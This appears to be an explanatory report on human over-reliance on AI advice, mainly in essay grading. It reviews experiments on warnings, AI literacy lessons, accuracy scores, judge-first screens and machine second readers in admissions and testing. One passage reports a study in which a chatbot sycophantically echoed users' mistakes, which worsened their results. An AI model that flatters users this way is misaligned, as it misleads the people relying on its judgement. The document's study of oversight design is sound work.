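In another pair of experiments, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made it less reliable as the experiment went on. According to TRR 318, a German research centre, calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to make it worse. One possible reason is that these participants found it harder to tell good advice from bad, so their suspicion led them to reject some of the good advice too.

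Megalokonomou also doubts that warnings are enough. She says teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong, and her team is developing training to help them do so. Her view may well be right, but the Greek experiment didn't test it, because none of the teachers saw a warning.

### Short lessons about AI

A lesson is a longer warning that can explain how the tool works and when it fails. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one with 36 final-year school students in Estonia. Nineteen students read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All 36 then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and four of the recommendations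 were wrong.

| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 37% | 19% |

The rise in under-reliance was statistically significant, but the difference in over-reliance was not. Half of the recommendations were correct, so these rates imply that students who had read the lesson were right to accept or reject a recommendation about 57 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for the others. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

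The experiment had only 36 students, though, so it could easily have missed a useful effect on over-reliance. Students also spent only about four minutes on the lesson's text. They did not report learning much more about ChatGPT's limitations than the other group, perhaps because they already knew about them.

A label that makes people doubt a tool doesn't help them do the task themselves. Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong recommendations but solved only 22 of those puzzles.

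Students who took longer to decide about a recommendation were less likely to accept it, whether it was correct or wrong, so the result does not clearly support slowing people down.

Other lessons and warnings have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and one by Chiang and Yin in which a short caution reduced over-reliance. That caution described a specific weakness, the AI's poorer performance on unfamiliar data, which may have helped people judge when to doubt it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. One small study therefore doesn't show that lessons fail in general, but a school shouldn't assume that a page of advice will protect anyone.

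Training users can also affect the advice they get. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines conversations in which a chatbot repeated users' mistakes back to them, which made both the advice and the users' final results worse. Training in AI literacy and prompt writing reduced the direct copying but did not stop users' mistakes from spreading into the advice. If a teacher tells a chatbot that an essay looks like an 11 and then asks for a mark, a reply of 11 may do little more than repeat the teacher's estimate. An "AI-generated" label would then make the mark look more independent than it is.

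### Accuracy scores and the choice of tool

A quality label can help someone choose between tools. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of good and poor AI systems. In each of ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or hand it to one of ten systems. Some participants knew nothing about the systems, while others saw an accuracy score for each. A further group also saw a data-quality score, which indicated how well each system would cope with new cases.

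Without accuracy scores, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were poor. With the scores, they avoided most of the poor systems and got better results, though the benefit shrank when most systems on the market were poor. The scores did not change how often people handed a task to AI.

Even people who saw both scores used AI less than they should have. They delegated only about 58 percent of the predictions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and on average they did around 20 percent worse than if they had delegated everything.

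The experiment is closer to a university choosing a grading tool than to a teacher looking at a mark of 14. A university that can compare the accuracy of several tools has a good chance of avoiding the worst one. But an overall accuracy of 90 percent doesn't help the teacher find the one mark in ten that is wrong. For that she needs a confidence label on each mark, which the experiment did not test. The accuracy scores in the experiment were also correct, whereas Erlei and his co-authors point out that real suppliers have an incentive to publish only favourable figures.

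### What students make of an AI grader

A visible label may affect whether students accept a mark or question it. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a grader's quality changed how 155 students in an introductory computing course in the United States perceived it. The students explained in plain English what short pieces of code did, and GPT-4 marked their answers. All of them knew that an AI was marking, but about half also read how the researchers had developed and tested the grader, took a short quiz on this, and saw the grader's accuracy on each question.

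The informed students rated the marking as more accurate, at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 for the others. They were no more willing to have the AI grade their exams, though both groups were fairly positive about that, with averages of 0.78 and 0.84. Only one of the nine survey questions showed a significant difference, so the effect on perceived accuracy could be due to chance.

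Because both groups knew about the AI, the study doesn't show how students react when they find out software produced their mark. Its participants were used to automatic grading and could already appeal to the course staff, which may be why the idea of AI-graded exams didn't bother them much. Some still wanted a person to check marks that counted, and more than a quarter of those who described a bad experience said the AI was too strict.

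The study did not measure whether the extra information made students better at noticing wrong marks. It could have made them worse, because it included the claim that the grader was about as accurate as a human. Orgill and her co-authors cite an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues in which students were less likely to notice the grader's mistake when it marked a wrong answer as correct, which harmed their learning. A reassuring accuracy score could make students even less likely to question such a mark.

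### Testing a status label

The evidence is strongest for warnings, at least where people can see the mistake once they look for it. Evidence also supports using accuracy scores to choose between tools. The Greek experiment shows that an origin label can change how teachers mark, but for harsh marks it made their marking worse.

None of these experiments tested a status label such as "draft" or "suggested score", which platforms use to present a tool as advisory. In the Greek study, teachers learned who had given the 5, and all of them were free to change it, whichever source they saw. We therefore can't tell whether they would have corrected harsh marks more often if the screen had called the 5 a draft.

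A school district or supplier could test whether labels change reliance by giving four groups of teachers essays with some deliberately wrong marks, labelled differently for each group: "AI mark", "AI draft mark", "colleague's mark" or "colleague's draft mark". If the word "draft" works, teachers who see it should correct more of the wrong marks without changing many more of the right ones.

Labelling an AI-generated mark "draft" might not make a teacher check it. She could take the label as an invitation to edit, or she could assume that somebody else will check the mark before it becomes final. The second reading is more likely where another member of staff signs off the grades. If that person assumes the teacher has already checked the mark, nobody may check it.

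## Whether it matters who asks and who judges first

Marking software can label a mark "draft", but a teacher can ignore the label. The software can also control what she does, for example by keeping the screen blank until she has entered her own mark. People often confuse three ways of doing this.

| Design choice | Version meant to keep the tool advisory | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the tool | It gives output only when the teacher asks (a user-initiated trigger) | She uses it selectively, where she wants help |
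| Who judges first | She records her own mark before she sees the tool's | Her mark protects her from anchoring on the tool's |
| What happens if she does nothing | No mark goes out | Leaving things alone is easy, so the default should be harmless |

Who asks for the software's mark, who judges first, and whether that mark is posted by default can each vary independently. A teacher might ask for a mark before she has read the essay, and the software might then post it at midnight unless she changes it. Another tool might show its mark without being asked, but only after she has entered hers, and never post anything itself.

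Selective use also has a weakness, because a teacher asks for help only when she thinks she needs it. If she has misread the poem but feels sure of her mark, she won't press the button. She may also start pressing it for every essay before reading, which would be much the same as having the tool show its marks automatically.

### An experiment with pictures of meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test of these ideas in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people rarely examine each piece of AI advice and instead form a general view of whether the AI is any good. They borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where a checklist or compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's quick judgement and makes her think.

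The experiment used 199 online workers. Each question showed a picture of a meal, and the participant had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. Some participants got no advice, and others saw it at once with an explanation, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. There were three forcing designs:

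- on demand, where participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button;
- delayed, where they waited 30 seconds for it;
- judge-first, where they made their own choice, saw the advice and could then change their answer.

The table gives the results for picking out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | The three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
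| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people who used them still did much worse on the questions with wrong advice than people who had no AI. They were also no more accurate overall than people who saw the advice immediately. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, so, going by the averages, people got about 67 percent of the other questions right with the forcing designs and about 72 percent with immediate advice. People using the forcing designs seem to have rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice, much like the students who read the lesson about ChatGPT.

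Buçinca and colleagues found that three forcing designs (asking for the advice, waiting for it, or judging first) together did better than immediate advice when the AI was wrong. They found no significant differences between the three, so the experiment can't show which is most useful.

The study only partly supports the finding it is also known for, that people disliked the designs that worked best. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but they were not significantly less willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78). The correlations do show a dislike, since people did best on wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking also liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice, yet their over-reliance fell from 77 to 57 percent. Among the others, it fell from 50 to 37 percent,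 which was not statistically significant.

A school that chose a grading screen based on teachers' preferences might therefore choose one that lets more mistakes through. But a 30-second wait before each of 120 marks would add an hour to a teacher's work, unless the teacher spent that time reading.

### What later studies add

A tool can change people's decisions without changing their accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say "yes". Participants were reluctant to say yes without recommendations and said it more readily with them, but performed equally well. Experts were better at telling the cases apart, but recommendations also affected how readily they said yes.

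For example, suppose two tutors each judge 100 essays for cheating and get 20 wrong. One misses 15 cheats and accuses 5 innocent students, while the other misses 5 and accuses 15. They are equally accurate, but students would rather have the first tutor. If a tool's recommendations turned the first kind of tutor into the second, a university that measured only accuracy would not notice. This is an indirect argument for judging first, because a tutor who records her view before seeing the recommendation has decided without the tool how much evidence she needs to accuse a student.

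Buçinca and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2019 study by Yiling Chen and Ben Green, the critic of human oversight. Its participants made better decisions when they saw an algorithm's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Forcing people to think can therefore raise accuracy, though it did not in the meal experiment.

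There is less evidence on who should start the tool. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) examined software that offers help when it detects that a user may need it. Participants' accounts suggested that some people might delay a judgement or action in the hope that help would arrive. A help button avoids this problem because users know no help will come until they press it. But participants disagreed about who should control the help, and three wanted it always available or wanted to set the triggers themselves.

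*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends small obstacles, such as an extra click, to slow people down at critical points. These obstacles must not make corrections harder, since Beck's participants made fewer of them when correcting took more effort. None of the experiments in this section compared marks that count by default with marks that count only if the teacher approves them. The main argument against posting marks automatically at midnight is therefore that they would count without her review if she were ill that evening.

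### Optional feedback at Princeton

Requiring teachers always to ask first could also have a drawback. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) tested AI drafts in a machine learning course at Princeton University in autumn 2025, with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. The teaching assistants had to mark every answer, but written comments were optional and had always been rare.

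The researchers added a "Done Grading" button to the course's marking software. After an assistant marked an answer and clicked the button, the software showed an AI-written comment for a random half of the answers. The assistant could send the comment, edit it or ignore it. For the other half, she saw no AI comment but could still write her own.

Across 2,828 answers, the drafts raised the share that got a comment by 10.8 percentage points, from a little over a fifth to about a third, judging by the paper's counts. Students rated the comments about equally useful with and without drafts (3.48 and 3.47 out of 5), but only some students gave ratings, and the researchers did not test whether students learned more. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because some assistants saved useful drafts and adapted them for other answers, possibly including some in the comparison group.

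The assistants did not write any faster per character. In interviews, they said the drafts helped them put into words what they already wanted to tell the student. This suggests that the benefit came from having something to start from, and an assistant who isn't planning to write a comment has little reason to press a button for a draft. The study had no group that had to request drafts, so we can't tell how much of the benefit an ask-first rule would remove, but it could plausibly be a good deal.

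The assistants used the drafts less as the term went on. When they gave feedback on an answer that had a draft, they used the draft 60 percent of the time on the first assignment and 34 percent on the last. They also gave less feedback overall, which some put down to growing workloads.

The assistants decided the mark before seeing any draft, because the instructors were worried about over-reliance. The drafts still acted as a check. After reading them, the assistants said they would have given a lower mark in 3.9 percent of cases, or about 55 answers. Nobody tested whether the lower marks would have been right, but the assistants could compare the draft with their own judgment, and some described going back and finding an error they had missed.

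The comments had no such protection. An assistant who reads a draft before writing anything may adopt its points even if she changes the words. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, found traces of AI suggestions in the wording and tone of what 47 people wrote about a short story. The traces were stronger when people saw a complete answer than when they saw an outline, although the two groups of texts also came from different tasks. This influence seems acceptable for optional comments, since the alternative was usually no comment at all, but it would matter more if the comments helped determine a grade.

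### A machine as second reader

Large tests have long used a form of judge-first marking in which the first judge doesn't need to see the machine's score. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes this method for essays in the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. One person scored each essay, and so did e-rater, a program made by the testing company ETS. If the two scores were close, the person's score stood. If they were too far apart, a second person read the essay and the final score was the average of the two human scores. If the two people disagreed by more than a point, a third person also scored it.

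The machine was used only to decide which essays needed another reader, and it added no points to anyone's result. A bad machine would therefore mostly waste readers' time. ETS researchers tested this by deliberately making theirs biased. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014) reports that this increased the need for extra human readings by 5 to 8 percent.

ETS has since given its machines a larger role in scoring. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for combining the human and machine scores. With a simple average, a 4 from a person and a 5 from the machine would become a 4.5, a score that no person gave. ETS has gone further with TOEFL, its test of English. According to its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026), the AI engine scores the writing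 and speaking answers, and human ratings are used to train and oversee it. A program introduced to check human scores can thus end up doing the scoring itself, under human oversight.

Virginia Tech, a public US university, adopted the older design for its admissions essays in 2025. Two staff members used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and an AI model score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025). Staff still make all admissions decisions. The university received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, and each applicant submits four short essays, so replacing one of the two readers could save more than 200,000 human readings a year.

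The lower threshold reduces how harsh a reader can be without triggering another reading from four points to two, assuming her colleague is right. But two points on each of four essays is still 8 out of 48, if the scores are simply added, and no gap would be large enough to bring in another person.

Virginia Tech says the AI is there to "confirm" the human score, but its FAQ does not specify whether the reader can see the AI's score before giving her own. The design depends on this order, because if she sees a 6 first and then gives a 7, the small gap shows only that she stayed close to the AI's score.

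The design saves time only where two people would otherwise have read the same essay. A teacher who marks alone still has to read all 120 essays and then review the disagreements, so a second reader can improve her marks but doesn't save her time. Texas's system, in which the machine scores first, can save more time.

### When both readers make the same mistake

A second reader can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose a university uses Virginia Tech's threshold for 1,000 essays. The human reader and the machine each score 100 essays three points too low and the rest correctly. The machine is equally accurate in both columns of this table, which differ only in how many essays both readers get wrong.

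| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Human score too low | 100 | 100 |
| Machine score too low | 100 | 100 |
| Both too low on the same essay | 10 | 60 |
| Essays that get a second human reader | 180 | 80 |
| Low scores that nobody checks | 10 | 60 |

In the first column, 90 essays get a second reader because only the human was wrong, and another 90 because only the machine was. The human and the machine both scored ten essays too low, but their scores don't differ, so the low score stands. In the second column, only 40 of the human's mistakes produce different scores. Six times as many applicants keep a score that is too low. The system still looks better, because human and machine disagree on 8 percent of the essays instead of 18 percent.

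An AI model is likely to share the mistakes of the people it is meant to check if it has learned from them. Virginia Tech trained its model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric, according to Fortune (2025). ETS (2024) says it builds its scoring AI to "replicate and reflect" human scoring. If readers undervalue plain writing, a model that has learned from them will confirm their low scores.

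This makes a low rate of disagreement hard to interpret. Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025), in *Operational validation evidence for the LANGUAGECERT automated writing scoring system*, report that only about 1.5 percent of scores on each task of an English test exceeded the threshold for disagreement, well below the usual rate between two people. The system may well be good, but one that had copied the human markers' bias could produce the same figure. The study comes from the test's own provider, which describes it as a first phase, with work on fairness to follow.

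A university could look for shared mistakes by sending some of the essays on which human and machine agree to another reader who has seen neither score. In the second column, 920 essays show no gap and 60 of them have a low score, so a random sample of 100 would contain six or seven of those. This works only if the new reader doesn't have the same bias, so if the whole admissions office undervalues plain writing, the university would need outside readers.

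### One click for a whole class

Suppose a teacher has 30 essays to mark and clicks "Grade all" in her software. The fact that she started the grading has very little bearing on whether the tool is advisory.

If the marks go straight to the students, the tool has decided the marks for all 30 essays, even though the teacher chose to use it.

If the click fills the gradebook with draft marks that she must confirm one by one, the tool is advisory under the approval test. But the button doesn't protect her from anchoring, because she pressed it before reading anything, much like the people in the meal experiment who saw the advice at once. A school that keeps this button should at least make changing a mark as easy as confirming it, and give her enough time to read the essays.

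The third possibility is that she has already marked all 30 essays, and the click shows the tool's marks beside hers and highlights the large gaps. If she does nothing, her own marks count. Here the tool is advisory on any of the three tests, provided she had time to mark properly. It would still be advisory if the comparison appeared automatically. Her judgement is protected because she made it first and it stands unless she changes it, so the button seems to be the least important of the three design choices for marks that count. This conclusion is based on how the designs work, since no experiment here tested the three choices separately.

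A button that runs the tool on one case at a time is only a slight improvement if the user has not already made up her mind. The proctor in the European Commission's example starts the tool himself, but he would be better protected if he first had to write down what he saw and whether he would report it.

Judge-first designs are also easy to evade. A teacher in a hurry can type 12 for every essay to unlock the tool's marks, or paste the essay into a chatbot and enter its mark as her own. Welzel and Vincent told their participants not to use outside AI tools, and still had to exclude 7 of the 54 for doing so. The software can't detect the chatbot, but it can record the first marks. If a teacher's first marks are nearly all the same and her final marks nearly all match the tool's, the school has good reason to think she isn't judging the essays first, and should ask whether she has time to.
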